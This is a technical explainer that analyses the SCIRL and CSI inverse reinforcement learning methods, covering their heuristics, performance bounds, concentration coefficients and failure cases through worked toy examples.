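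The formal version in the 2012 paper uses a virtual state, which has no features and where every action has the same effect as the expert's action in s. Taken literally, this gives γμ(s,πE(s)) + (1 − γ)φ(s) rather than the formula's γμ(s,πE(s)), because an agent that leaves s for the virtual state has already collected φ(s). The formula describes an agent that collects nothing for one step and then starts again from s. The extra term has little effect on what follows, but the assumption that a wasted step has no features has a large effect.

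The simplest version also estimates μ for the expert's own actions from a single recorded trajectory s₁, …, s_N, by adding up what came next:

μ̂(sᵢ,aᵢ) = φ(sᵢ) + γφ(sᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(N−i) φ(s_N)

Klein and colleagues say that this version has the weakest guarantees. With one run per state, the estimate is noisy when the environment is random, so Klein recommends it for nearly deterministic problems. The estimate also omits everything after the recording stops. At γ = 0.9, a state with 20 recorded steps from there to the end gets 88% of the full weight, a state with 10 gets 65%, and the last state gets 10%. In a long recording, the observer can avoid most of this error by using the last 43 states in the sums but not as training examples. The highway trajectories were too short for this, with between 3 and 20 steps.

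Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic does not fit their analysis, which requires accurate feature expectations for all actions. Klein adds in his thesis that the theory cannot easily be extended to cover it. Yet their highway experiment used the single-trajectory version, as did both SCIRL experiments in the thesis. SCIRL did well in these experiments, but the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

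### What the heuristic does to the reward

The derivation below shows how the heuristic affects the large-margin objective J. The derivation and the examples after it are new and do not come from the SCIRL papers.

Write mᵢ for μ̂(sᵢ,aᵢ), the estimated feature expectation of the expert's action in example i. The expert's action has the score θᵀmᵢ, and every other action has the score γθᵀmᵢ. The expert's lead is therefore (1 − γ)θᵀmᵢ over all of them, and the objective becomes

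J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ max( 0, 1 − (1 − γ)θᵀmᵢ ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Setting the subgradient to zero gives the form of the solution:

θ = (1 − γ)/(λN) · Σᵢ αᵢ mᵢ, with every αᵢ between 0 and 1

αᵢ is 1 if the expert's lead in example i is below 1, and 0 if it is above 1. So θ is a sum of the expert's feature expectations with non-negative weights. With exact feature expectations, θ is a sum of differences between the feature expectations of the expert's action and those of its rivals, and these differences can have either sign.

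If the reward features are never negative, as with state indicators or the bell-shaped features used for mountain car, θ can't have a negative component and no state can have a negative reward. A feature that never appears in the recordings gets a weight of exactly zero. The highway expert's true reward is negative for collisions, but the lowest reward the heuristic can give them is zero, the same as for a harmless state that the expert happened not to reach. If the expert has a collision during the recording, the weight of that collision can only go up.

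The objective also no longer depends on the expert's actions. In the single-trajectory version, mᵢ depends only on the sequence of states, so swapping all the action labels in the recording would leave θ unchanged. Training only has to find weights that give the expert's future a positive value, and these need not capture what distinguishes the expert's choice from the alternatives.

A constant reward can separate the expert's action from the alternatives in every example. If every state has reward c, the full discounted total is c/(1 − γ) and the expert's lead is exactly c. At c = 1 the hinge loss is therefore zero in every example, whereas with exact feature expectations it would be 1. The penalty on ‖θ‖² is then the only term in the objective that can make another reward preferable.

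Training accuracy is therefore no longer a useful warning sign. For the expert who always changes state, the exact version of SCIRL produced a classifier that performed at chance. With the heuristic and a small λ, the same expert yields 100% training accuracy and the reward (1, 1), for which every policy is optimal.

The effect is even clearer when the penalty λ is so large that no example reaches a lead of 1, because every αᵢ is then 1. For a long recording, θ is then the average of φ(s) over the states the expert visited, divided by λ. If the features are state indicators, each state's reward is proportional to how often the expert visited it.

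The result also depends on how the observer codes the features. Suppose the expert always stays on the road. If the feature is 1 on the road and 0 off it, the heuristic gives it a positive weight, so leaving the road lowers the reward. If the feature is 1 off the road and 0 on it, the expert never accumulates any of it, so its weight is zero and leaving the road doesn't affect the reward. Exact feature expectations would give the first feature a positive weight and the second a negative one, provided some available action leads off the road.

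### A failure with two states

In the G/B problem, the heuristic replaces the feature expectations of the alternatives as follows.

| State | Action | Exact μ(s,a) | μ(s,a) with the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Expert's action | (3.39, 6.61) | (3.39, 6.61) |
| G | Other action | (3.39, 6.61) | (3.06, 5.94) |
| B | Climb (expert) | (2.48, 7.52) | (2.48, 7.52) |
| B | Stay | (2.23, 7.77) | (2.23, 6.77) |

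The expert's lead is now 0.34θ_G + 0.66θ_B in state G and 0.25θ_G + 0.75θ_B in state B. The shortest θ that makes both leads at least 1 is about (0.62, 1.20). This reward makes B almost twice as good as G, although the expert values only G.

Under the reward (0.62, 1.20), the optimal policy is to stay in B. Starting from B, this policy is worth 11.98, compared with 10.53 for the expert's policy. Under the expert's real reward of 1 in G and 0 in B, an agent that starts in B and stays there earns nothing, while the expert earns 2.48.

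Tuning λ can't fix this, because every weighted sum of (3.39, 6.61) and (2.48, 7.52) with non-negative weights has a larger second component than first. B therefore ranks higher for every λ and every mixture of the two states in the data. A longer recording would only estimate the same two vectors more accurately.

Klein warns that the heuristic probably fails where a single mistake is irrecoverable, since it assumes that the expert can get back on course. But it is also wrong in B, where staying is a recoverable mistake that delays the expert by exactly one step, as in the story of the prankster. In the table, the heuristic's value for staying differs from the exact one by (0, 1), the feature of the step wasted in B. That missing feature would show that the expert climbs to get away from B. In G, the heuristic gives the expert's action a lead over the other action, although the two are identical.

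### When the heuristic should work

The heuristic rewards whatever the expert accumulates, so it should work when the expert spends its time where the reward is. This requires an environment, such as the toy road, where the expert can reach good states quickly and stay in them. With equal numbers of examples from both lanes and λ = 0.1, the heuristic gives the rough lane a reward of 0.12 and the smooth lane 1.10. The exact calculation gave −0.56 and 0.56. Both reward functions make the expert optimal.

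The highway problem is similar. Its expert likes speed and dislikes collisions and leaving the road, and a competent driver can go fast on the road for most of a trip. The recordings therefore consist mostly of states that combine speed with an open lane, and crashes are rare or absent. The heuristic performed close to the expert there, as the derivation would lead one to expect. This result is weak evidence that the heuristic would work on problems where the expert spends little time in the states that matter most. For example, a courier spends most of the day driving and a few minutes handing over parcels, so the heuristic would give the driving most of the reward.

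Klein reports that SCIRL came close to the expert on mountain car once the data contained at least one complete run, even though the car spends nearly all its time in the valley and the reward is at the exit. The truncation error may be part of the reason. The estimated total for the last recorded state contains only that state's own features, so its reward has to be 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, for the expert's lead to reach 1. If the recording never repeats a state, each state has its own indicator feature, and λ is very small, the exact solution is a reward of 10 in the last state and 1 in every other visited state.

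The largest reward falls on the goal if the recording stops because the expert has reached it, but on an arbitrary state if the recording stops because somebody switched off the recorder. Mountain car's overlapping features and ordinary values of λ would make this effect less distinct, so its role in Klein's result remains a conjecture.

Lee and colleagues had less success with SCIRL on mountain car and two other tasks. They found that training was unreliable, partly because their version depended on LSTD, and that the heuristic's hyperparameters were hard to tune. The published formula has no adjustable setting apart from γ, so it isn't clear which hyperparameters they mean. They also used features learned by a neural network rather than state indicators. The heuristic treats a feature value of zero as meaning that nothing of value is present, which may not be true of learned features.

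If an observer can arrange even a few non-expert actions, using them directly in LSTD-μ is better than relying on the heuristic. Otherwise, a simple check is to compare the recovered reward with how often the expert visits each state. If both rank the states in the same way, the reward may reflect little more than those visit frequencies.

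## What does SCIRL's guarantee promise, and when is it empty?

SCIRL's guarantee is an upper limit on how far the expert can be from optimal under the reward that the method returns. Klein and colleagues prove it as Theorem 1 of the 2012 paper:

0 ≤ E[ V*(s) − V^πE(s) ] ≤ Cf/(1 − γ) · ( ε̄Q + εc · 2γ‖R‖∞/(1 − γ) )

Both value functions are computed under the learned reward R, and the expectation is over states s drawn from the expert's stationary distribution, ρE. The middle term is the average value the expert loses by not following the best policy for R. On the right, εc is the classification error over ρE, and ‖R‖∞ is the largest absolute reward in any state.

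The term ε̄Q measures the effect of errors in the estimated feature expectations. For each action, the error is the difference between the classifier's score θᵀμ̂(s,a) and the true action value θᵀμ(s,a). The term is the largest error minus the smallest in each state, averaged over ρE. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels, and it doesn't change how the actions rank.

The concentration coefficient Cf compares the states other policies can reach with the states the expert visits. Suppose an agent starts in a state drawn from ρE and acts for t steps, with a free choice of policy at each step. Then

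c(t) = max Pr(the agent is in s after t steps) / ρE(s)

where the maximum is over all states s and all choices of policies, and Cf = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ c(t). If some policy can be in a state ten times as often as the expert is, c(t) is at least 10 for that t. The coefficient comes from Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, who used it to analyse planning with approximate value functions.

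### Why the bound holds

The proof has three steps. It starts with the Bellman residual

b(s) = maxₐ Q^πE(s,a) − V^πE(s)

which is what the expert would gain in s from a single best deviation, followed by its usual policy. If b is zero everywhere, the policy improvement theorem implies that the expert is optimal.

The first step bounds the whole shortfall by these one-step gains. An agent that follows the optimal policy gains at most b(s) on the expert in the current state, plus γ times the expected shortfall in the next one. Substituting this inequality into itself again and again gives

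V*(s) − V^πE(s) ≤ E[ b(s₀) + γb(s₁) + γ²b(s₂) + … ]

along the path of the optimal policy from s₀ = s. But the error terms are averages over the expert's states, and this path may lead elsewhere. Since the agent is in any state after t steps at most c(t) times as often as the expert, the average of b(s_t) is at most c(t) times its average over ρE. Adding up the discounted terms produces the factor Cf/(1 − γ).

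The proof must still bound the average of b over ρE. It splits b into the gain from replacing the classifier's action with the best one and the gain from replacing the expert's action with the classifier's. The second step of the proof bounds the first gain. The classifier picks the action with the highest estimated score, so its choice can be worse than the best action only if errors in μ̂ reverse the order of the two. The gain is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest error in that state, which averages to ε̄Q.

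The third step bounds the difference in value between the expert's action and the one the classifier predicts. The two actions differ only when the classifier is wrong, which happens with probability εc. Even then, both earn the same immediate reward, because R depends only on the state, so only the discounted value of the next state can differ. State values lie between −‖R‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖R‖∞/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most 2γ‖R‖∞/(1 − γ).

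The last step is pessimistic because it treats every misclassification as if it moved the agent from the best possible future to the worst. On the highway, confusing "accelerate" with "keep speed" when the road is empty would count as much as steering into a truck.

### How small the errors have to be

Klein and colleagues point out that the bound does not depend on the scale of the reward, so we can set ‖R‖∞ to 1. The largest conceivable shortfall is then 2/(1 − γ), the difference between earning 1 forever and −1 forever. An upper bound above this figure carries no information. Even with perfect feature expectations (ε̄Q = 0), the theorem is therefore informative only if

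εc < (1 − γ)/(γCf)

| Discount factor | Cf = 1 | Cf = 10 | Cf = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| γ = 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.53% | 0.053% |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |

Just below these thresholds, the bound still allows almost any shortfall. At γ = 0.99 and Cf = 1, a classifier that is right 99% of the time gives a bound of 198, while the largest possible shortfall is 200.

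The first column is also a limiting case, because Cf is above 1 in any problem where the agent's choices matter. Cf can equal 1 only if no policy can change how often the agent is in each state. All actions must then have the same effect in every state the expert visits, since switching to an action with a different effect would change those frequencies. Every policy is therefore optimal in those states.

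The size of the coefficient depends on the problem. Munos shows that, relative to a uniform distribution over N states, it ranges from 1, if every action leads to every state with equal probability, to N, if some policy sends the agent to the same state from everywhere. It can also stay small in large problems. For a chain of N states in which each step left or right succeeds 90% of the time, Munos finds c(t) ≤ 1 + 0.9t, which at γ = 0.9 gives a coefficient of at most 9.1 for any N. Munos recommends a comparison distribution that is spread fairly evenly, but SCIRL's theorem uses the expert's own distribution, and competent experts tend to stay in a small part of the state space.

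Checking the condition also takes data. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 400 independent test transitions, roughly the scale of the highway experiment, we can be 95% confident only that εc is below about 0.75%. At that problem's γ of 0.9, this makes the guarantee informative only if Cf is below about 15, which requires the expert's driving to cover the road fairly well. Nobody has reported Cf for that problem.

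### When the coefficient is infinite

On the toy road, the expert settles in the smooth lane, so the rough lane has probability 0 under its stationary distribution. Another policy can switch to the rough lane in one step, so c(1) has a zero in its denominator and Cf is infinite. The theorem therefore places no limit on the expert's shortfall, even though SCIRL's reward for this problem makes the expert exactly optimal.

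Klein generally assumes that the expert can reach every state in finite time, so Cf is finite when there are finitely many states. But a finite Cf can still be too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose each manoeuvre on the toy road puts the car in the wrong lane 1% of the time. The expert now spends 1% of its time in the rough lane, while another policy could spend 99% there, and at γ = 0.9 this makes Cf about 89. The bound is then useful only if the classification error is below 0.12%. Choosing the wrong action in the rough lane alone gives an error of 1%, so the classifier has to be right in both lanes.

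Recording the expert from more varied starting points can keep the guarantee from being empty. The proof doesn't require ρE to be stationary, so it works for any distribution of recorded states, as long as Cf, both error terms and the shortfall all use that distribution. If the toy-road recordings contain both lanes equally often, no policy can be in either lane more than twice as often as that lane appears in the data, and Cf is 1.9. With exact feature expectations and no classification errors, the bound is then zero, which matches the result. The highway recordings started in random states, which probably improved their coverage in the same way.

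The coefficient can also be larger than the proof requires. The proof's first step follows only the optimal policy for the learned reward, whereas Cf takes the worst case over every sequence of policies. On the toy road, that optimal policy is the expert's own, so it never leaves the smooth lane. A coefficient for this policy alone would be 1, even with the original recordings. CSI's bound has a coefficient of this narrower kind, as do later analyses of learning from fixed data, including *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

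*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) relaxes the worst case in another way. It shows that, in approximate planning, the loss depends on an average of the squared ratio between two state distributions rather than on the largest ratio. A few rarely visited states therefore loosen the bound less. The first step of SCIRL's proof has a similar form, so a similar refinement seems likely to work there.

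For SCIRL, though, a coefficient for one policy is more useful for explaining success than for certifying it. Computing the coefficient requires the optimal policy for the learned reward, which means solving the planning problem. An observer who has done that could estimate the expert's shortfall directly, without a bound.

### Is the expert's policy the only optimal one?

Klein and colleagues conclude from the theorem that, with the true feature expectations and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is the unique optimal policy for the learned reward. The theorem does not support a claim this strong, for two reasons.

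Coverage is the more serious problem. Both error terms are averages over ρE, so they can be zero while the classifier is wrong in states the expert never visits. The proof in Klein's thesis goes from a zero average to a statement about all states, which is valid only if ρE gives every state a positive probability.

Here is a small example that isn't from the SCIRL papers. Three rooms in a row have temperatures of 1, 0 and 2, and temperature is the only reward feature. The actions are "left" and "right", and an agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is. The expert always goes left, so it eventually stays in room 1. With γ = 0.9, its feature expectation in room 1 is 10 for going left and 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1 for going right once and then returning.

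SCIRL needs a lead of 1, so 0.9θ ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is θ = 1.11. The feature expectations are exact and the classifier is always right in room 1, so both error terms are zero. But the learned reward is 1.11 in room 1 and 2.22 in room 3. An agent that walks to room 3 and stays there collects 19.1, compared with 11.1 for the expert. The expert is therefore not optimal even in room 1, the only room it occupies, because considering only a single step to the right misses the reward available after two.

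The theorem still holds because Cf is infinite here. Recordings from all three rooms would have revealed the problem. A positive θ mispredicts the expert in rooms 2 and 3, and a negative θ does so in room 1, so no reward based on temperature can explain this expert.

Ties are the other gap in the corollary. In the problem with states G and B, both actions in G have the same effect, so they get the same score. A classifier that breaks the tie in the expert's favour makes no errors, but a policy that takes the other action in G is just as good. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that closes both gaps for finite-horizon problems. The expert's policy is uniquely optimal if, in every state, every action the expert does not take is strictly worse under the action values of the expert's policy. For SCIRL, that requires exact feature expectations, and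 the expert's action must score strictly higher than every other action in all states, including those without data.

### Near-optimal for which reward?

The theorem measures the shortfall with the learned reward because the observer has no other. By this criterion alone, the zero reward would be perfect. Klein writes that what really matters is how well a policy that is optimal for the learned reward performs under the expert's true reward, but estimating this requires the true reward, which the observer is trying to find.

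Theorem 1 is about the expert's behaviour under the learned reward. It does not limit how badly an agent trained on that reward can do under the expert's own reward. Arora and Doshi instead describe the guarantee for SCIRL and CSI as one about the optimality of the learned behaviour.

*Reward Compatibility*, which studies the same kind of shortfall under the name "(non)compatibility", gives an example where two rewards leave the expert with the same small shortfall but produce agents that perform very differently. An expert chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a soup, and picks the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. A second swaps the values of the cake and the soup. The expert's shortfall is 0.01 under both, but an agent trained on the first reward chooses the cake, and an agent trained on the second chooses the soup. If the expert's true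 values are 1 for the muffin, 0.9 for the cake and 0 for the soup, the first agent loses a tenth of the available reward and the second loses all of it.

### Errors for actions the expert never takes

The term ε̄Q includes every action in every state the expert visits. A bad estimate for one other action is enough to widen the gap between the largest and smallest error, even if the feature expectations for the expert's own actions are accurate. Klein calls ε̄Q the least controllable term in the bound.

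The theorem holds for any estimate μ̂, so formally it also covers the delay heuristic. What is missing is any reason for ε̄Q to be small. In the G/B problem, the heuristic led to a reward of 0.62 in G and 1.20 in B, and we can calculate every term for it:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of time the expert spends in G and B | 27% and 73% |
| Gap between largest and smallest error in G and B | 1.00 and 1.20 |
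| ε̄Q | 1.14 |
| εc | 0 |
| Cf | 1.33 |
| Bound on the expert's shortfall | 15.2 |
| Actual shortfall | 1.39 |

The bound is correct but useless here, because all rewards lie between 0.62 and 1.20, so the values of any two policies can differ by at most 5.8. An observer with only expert data also could not have calculated ε̄Q.

Some later guarantees avoid this difficulty by assuming a different kind of expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* assumes that the expert takes every action with positive probability in almost every state, so the demonstrations contain evidence about all actions.

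### The classification error depends on μ

The two error terms are not independent. The classifier can only rank actions by weighted sums of the components of μ̂, so μ̂ determines which policies it can represent. Klein and colleagues call this a "hidden dependency" and expect it to cause no problems in practice if the reward features are well chosen and the estimation error is small.

The expert who always changes state shows how poorly chosen features affect the bound. With exact feature expectations, SCIRL's classifier does no better than chance on this expert, so εc is 50%. If the data contain both states equally often, Cf is 1.9 and the bound is informative only if εc is below 5.8%. The delay heuristic lowers εc to zero, but only because its estimates of the feature expectations are wrong. This error raises ε̄Q from 0 to 1 and makes the bound 19, even though the recovered reward is constant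 and so the real shortfall is zero. A low classification error is therefore reassuring only if the feature expectations are also accurate.

The classification error εc can also be high when the expert is exactly optimal for the learned reward. In the G/B problem with exact feature expectations, a classifier that breaks the tie in G at random disagrees with the expert on half of the visits to G. This makes εc about 14%, well above the 8.4% at which the bound becomes uninformative. Checking whether the mispredicted actions have nearly the same scores as the expert's can help distinguish such ties from poor features.

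## How does CSI get a reward without feature expectations?

CSI first trains an ordinary classifier and only then uses data on the environment's transitions. It treats the classifier's scores as action values and finds the reward that would produce them. This takes one subtraction per recorded transition, followed by a regression, so the observer never has to estimate μ.

### From scores to rewards

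If the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, the Bellman equation for the optimal action-value function is

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

Finding Q* from R is a planning problem, because Q* appears on both sides. Finding R from Q* only means moving a term across:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

*Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls this a "reversed Bellman equation". CSI puts a classifier's score function q(s,a) in place of Q*. The result, written R_q below, still contains the transition probabilities, which the observer usually doesn't know. CSI therefore uses recorded transitions instead:

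1. Train any score-based classifier on the expert's state-action pairs, and keep its score function q(s,a).
2. For each recorded transition (sⱼ, aⱼ, s′ⱼ), compute r̂ⱼ = q(sⱼ,aⱼ) − γ maxₐ q(s′ⱼ,a).
3. Train a regression model to predict r̂ⱼ from (sⱼ,aⱼ). Its prediction R̂(s,a) is the reward.

The method is "cascaded" because the first supervised step produces the training data for the second. The transitions in step 2 can come from anyone and ideally include many different actions. Unlike LSTD-μ, CSI doesn't need the expert's choice in the states those actions lead to, because it uses the classifier's choice instead.

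Geist (2016) points out in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* that each r̂ⱼ is an unbiased sample of R_q(sⱼ,aⱼ). In the problem with states G and B, climbing from B succeeds with probability 0.3. Suppose the highest score is 3 in G and 1 in B, and climbing is the highest-scoring action in B. A successful climb then gives the sample 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7, and a failed one gives 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. Weighted by their probabilities, these samples average −0.44, which equals R_q(B,climb).

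Regression with squared errors converges to this average if the model is flexible enough, whereas regression with absolute errors would converge to the median, 0.1. On mountain car, Klein used support vector regression, whose loss behaves more like the absolute error. This did no harm because mountain car is deterministic, but it could bias the reward in a noisy environment.

CSI's regression takes a state and an action as input and outputs a reward. It uses recorded transitions, each of which contributes a single observed next state. CSI never estimates a transition probability and never runs SCIRL. A widely read survey by Arora and Doshi (2018) incorrectly states that CSI uses regression on simulated demonstrations to estimate the transition model, and then learns the reward. The 2021 journal version repeats this and adds that CSI learns the reward "using scirl".

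### The two-state problem again

In the two-state problem, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. Suppose the classifier gives the expert's action a score of 1 and the other action a score of 0. The highest score is then 1 in both states, so CSI subtracts 0.9 × 1 from every action's score. The expert's actions get a reward of 0.1 and the others get −0.9.

These rewards reproduce the scores. An expert who collects 0.1 forever has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and a single deviation has a value of −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

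The last two columns of the table apply the same subtraction to the scores that SCIRL found for this problem.

| State | Action | Next state | Simple score | Reward | SCIRL's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move (expert) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.44 | −0.56 |
| 1 | Stay | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 3.44 | −0.56 |
| 2 | Stay (expert) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Move | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 4.56 | 0.56 |

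SCIRL's reward, which depends only on the state, can be recovered from its scores. Both score functions predict the same actions with a lead of 1. They differ only by an amount added equally to every action's score in a state. This amount changes the reward, but no classifier can detect it from the expert's choices.

The simple scores produce a reward that doesn't indicate which state is better. Apart from the constant 0.1, it is the reward of 0 and −1 that Lazzati and colleagues described as always available. If the two buttons swap effects, an agent that plans with this reward still presses "move" in state 1 and stays there forever, unlike one that plans with SCIRL's reward.

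A reward on state-action pairs can also explain the expert who always changes state, for whom exact SCIRL returned zero. CSI with simple scores again gives 0.1 for changing state and −0.9 for staying, so changing state is the only optimal policy. But the regression must be able to represent such a reward. If it used only the state as input and all four state-action pairs were equally common in the data, it would predict the average, −0.4, in both states, and every policy would be optimal.

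### Every score function fits some reward

The subtraction works for any function q, even if the classifier is poor. By construction, q satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward R_q, and that equation has only one solution. If two functions both solved it, applying the right-hand side would leave them unchanged, but it would also shrink the largest difference between them to at most γ times its size. Since γ < 1, that difference must be zero. So q is the optimal action-value function of R_q, and the classifier's policy is optimal for R_q.

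Conversely, every reward has exactly one optimal action-value function, and the subtraction recovers the reward from that function. Piot, Geist and Pietquin use this one-to-one correspondence in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show that the two problems are equivalent. Score functions that rank the expert's action first in every state correspond exactly to rewards that make the expert's policy the only optimal one.

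Geist describes CSI and SCIRL as two ways to use this correspondence. CSI searches for a score function and converts it into a reward, while SCIRL searches for a reward whose implied scores rank the expert's actions first. Strictly, SCIRL's scores are the action values of the expert's policy, which are the optimal action values only if the expert is optimal for that reward.

The conversion always succeeds, so its success is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the expert. Even a classifier trained on random labels yields a reward for which its predictions are optimal. The reward R_q contains only information from the classifier's scores and the environment's transitions.

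Planning exactly with R_q in the same environment therefore returns the classifier's policy, including its mistakes. When CSI does better than plain classification in that environment, as it did in Klein's experiments, the improvement must come from the difference between R_q and the fitted reward R̂.

### How the regression can help or hurt

An example that isn't from the CSI papers shows how such an improvement can arise. Suppose the regression has a separate indicator feature for each state-action pair and uses least squares, choosing the smallest weights when several solutions fit equally well. Pairs that never occur in the data then get a reward of zero.

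When the scores are simple and the data cover every action in the states the expert visited, the expert's actions get a reward of 0.1, other actions in those states get −0.9, and everything in unvisited states gets 0. An agent that starts in an unvisited state will move to a visited one if it can, even though nobody demonstrated how, because following the expert from there earns 0.1 at every step. The classifier alone would choose arbitrarily in the unvisited state because it has no data for it.

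However, this depends on an arbitrary constant in the classifier's scores. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but the expert's actions now get a reward of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and the others get −2 + 0.9 = −1.1. Unvisited states still get 0, which is now the highest reward available, so an agent that starts in one avoids the states the expert visited. If the regression had data for every state-action pair, the same subtraction would have lowered every reward by 0.2 and changed no optimal policy.

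The highway experiment probably involved an effect of this kind. Klein fitted the reward by least squares with the classifier's 3,645 features, but even the largest dataset had at most 2,000 training samples for the regression. The data therefore could not determine all the weights, and the reward in many unvisited states must have depended on which of the equally good fits the software returned. The formula in Klein's thesis inverts a matrix that has no inverse in this case, so the software must have used a pseudo-inverse or a small penalty.

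### When only expert data exist

With recordings of the expert alone, step 2 produces samples only for the expert's own actions. Klein warns that a regression model trained on these samples may well give other actions a higher reward, since nothing in the data prevents it. The proposed remedy is to add artificial samples. For every recorded state sᵢ and every action other than aᵢ, the training set gets a sample with the reward

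r_min = minᵢ r̂ᵢ − 1

On the highway problem, with five actions, 400 recorded transitions lead to 1,600 artificial samples, so 80% of the regression data is invented.

The heuristic assumes that any departure from the expert's choice earns a lower immediate reward than anything the expert did, whatever state it leads to. Klein justifies this by noting that many earlier methods also require the expert's choices to score higher than the alternatives by a margin. But the margin in those methods usually applies to long-term value, not immediate reward.

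SCIRL's delay heuristic, which assumes that a wrong action only wastes time, failed in the G/B problem. With simple scores, CSI's heuristic assigns a reward of 0.1 to climbing and −0.9 to staying, so the expert is optimal. But the reward is no higher in G than in B, although the expert values only G. The heuristic also gives the two actions in G rewards that differ by 1, even though they have the same effect there.

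In this problem and the earlier two-state problem, the artificial reward equals the exact one because simple scores have a lead of 1 and the heuristic also subtracts 1. In general, the match depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies R_q by 10 without changing any optimal policy, but the heuristic still subtracts 1.

The following derivation, also new, shows when this matters. Assume a deterministic environment, a perfect classifier and a regression that fits every sample. Let v(s) be the highest score in state s. The expert's action in s leads to s′ and is worth v(s) in total. Since r_min is at least 1 below the expert's reward in s, which is v(s) − γv(s′), a deviation to another recorded state s″ is worth at most

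v(s) − 1 + γ( v(s″) − v(s′) )

It can therefore beat the expert's action only if it leads to a state whose highest score exceeds v(s′) by more than 1/γ.

Suppose the expert walks from A to B to C and stays in C. The expert could jump straight from A to C, but never does because jumping is dangerous. The highest scores are 1 in A, 3 in B and 5 in C, and jumping scores 0. The expert's rewards are then −1.7 in A, −1.5 in B and 0.5 in C, so r_min is −2.7. The exact reward for jumping would be 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5. With the heuristic, jumping is worth −2.7 + 4.5 = 1.8, compared with 1 for walking, so the optimal policy jumps.

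Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but reverses the result. The artificial reward becomes −1.17, and jumping is worth −0.72, compared with 0.1 for walking.

An observer can avoid this failure by rescaling the scores so that the highest score in each recorded state differs by at most 1 from the highest in any other. But the more the scores shrink, the more the fixed penalty dominates, and the closer the reward comes to 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for the rest. Rescaling also can't help when a deviation leads to an unrecorded state, because the reward is then whatever the regression extrapolates.

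### What the guarantee says

The bound for CSI, which Klein attributes to Bilal Piot, has the same left-hand side as SCIRL's:

0 ≤ E[ V*(s) − V^πE(s) ] ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · ( εc Δq + εR (1 + C*) )

Both value functions use the fitted reward R̂, and the average is again over the expert's stationary distribution ρE. Δq is the largest gap between the highest and lowest score in any one state. The regression error εR is the difference between R̂ and R_q for the action where they differ most in each state, averaged over ρE. C* is a concentration coefficient like SCIRL's Cf, but it covers only the optimal policy for R̂.

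The proof first replaces R̂ with R_q, which changes the values of the two policies it compares. For the expert, the change is at most εR/(1 − γ), because the expert stays in its own stationary distribution. The optimal policy for R̂ may visit other states, so its change can be up to C* times as large.

The remaining quantity is the expert's shortfall under R_q. The classifier's policy is optimal for this reward, so the expert loses value only when it disagrees with the classifier. Each disagreement reduces its value by at most Δq and occurs with probability εc at every step, so the discounted total loss is at most εcΔq/(1 − γ).

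| Part of the bound | SCIRL | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Classification errors | Cf · εc · 2γ‖R‖∞/(1 − γ)² | εc · Δq/(1 − γ) |
| Other estimation errors | Cf · ε̄Q/(1 − γ), from the feature expectations | (1 + C*) · εR/(1 − γ), from the regression |
| Policies in the coefficient | Worst sequence of policies | Optimal policy for R̂ |

CSI's bound doesn't multiply the classification error by a concentration coefficient. Wrong scores in states the expert never visits don't matter if the regression is exact, because R_q compensates for them. If the classifier gives an unvisited state a very high score, the reward for entering it falls by the same amount, discounted. SCIRL's failure in the three-room example therefore can't happen with R_q, but the regression has to reproduce all the compensating rewards.

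With simple scores, the classification term is exact. At γ = 0.9, an error rate of 5% gives the expert a shortfall of 0.05 × 1/0.1 = 0.5, out of a possible 10 for rewards of 0.1 and −0.9. SCIRL's bound at the same error rate is 9 out of a possible 20, even with perfect feature expectations and Cf = 1. However, CSI's task here is easier. Its reward is lower by 1 for each action that differs from the classifier's prediction, so the small shortfall only confirms that the classifier usually agrees with the expert.

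Geist writes the bound in a form closer to SCIRL's, replacing Δq with 2‖R‖∞/(1 − γ) and multiplying both error terms by the same coefficient. For the simple scores, Δq is 1 and the term that replaces it is 18. Klein notes that Δq may include a factor of 1/(1 − γ), in which case the two methods' bounds grow equally fast with the time horizon.

The coefficient C* is often smaller than Cf. On the toy road, where Cf was infinite, C* is 1 if the optimal policy for R̂ is the expert's own. An observer can't assume this in advance, since it is close to what the bound is meant to establish. Klein suggests instead using the largest coefficient of any single policy, which is no larger than Cf. On the toy road, this coefficient is also infinite.

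Klein expects εR to be easier to control than ε̄Q, the error from SCIRL's feature expectations, because regression is a standard problem with well-studied methods. But εR, like ε̄Q, includes every action in the states the expert visits, so keeping it small requires data on non-expert actions there. The theorem doesn't apply when the observer uses the expert-only heuristic, as Klein acknowledges, because the artificial samples are not samples of R_q. All of Klein's CSI experiments used this heuristic.

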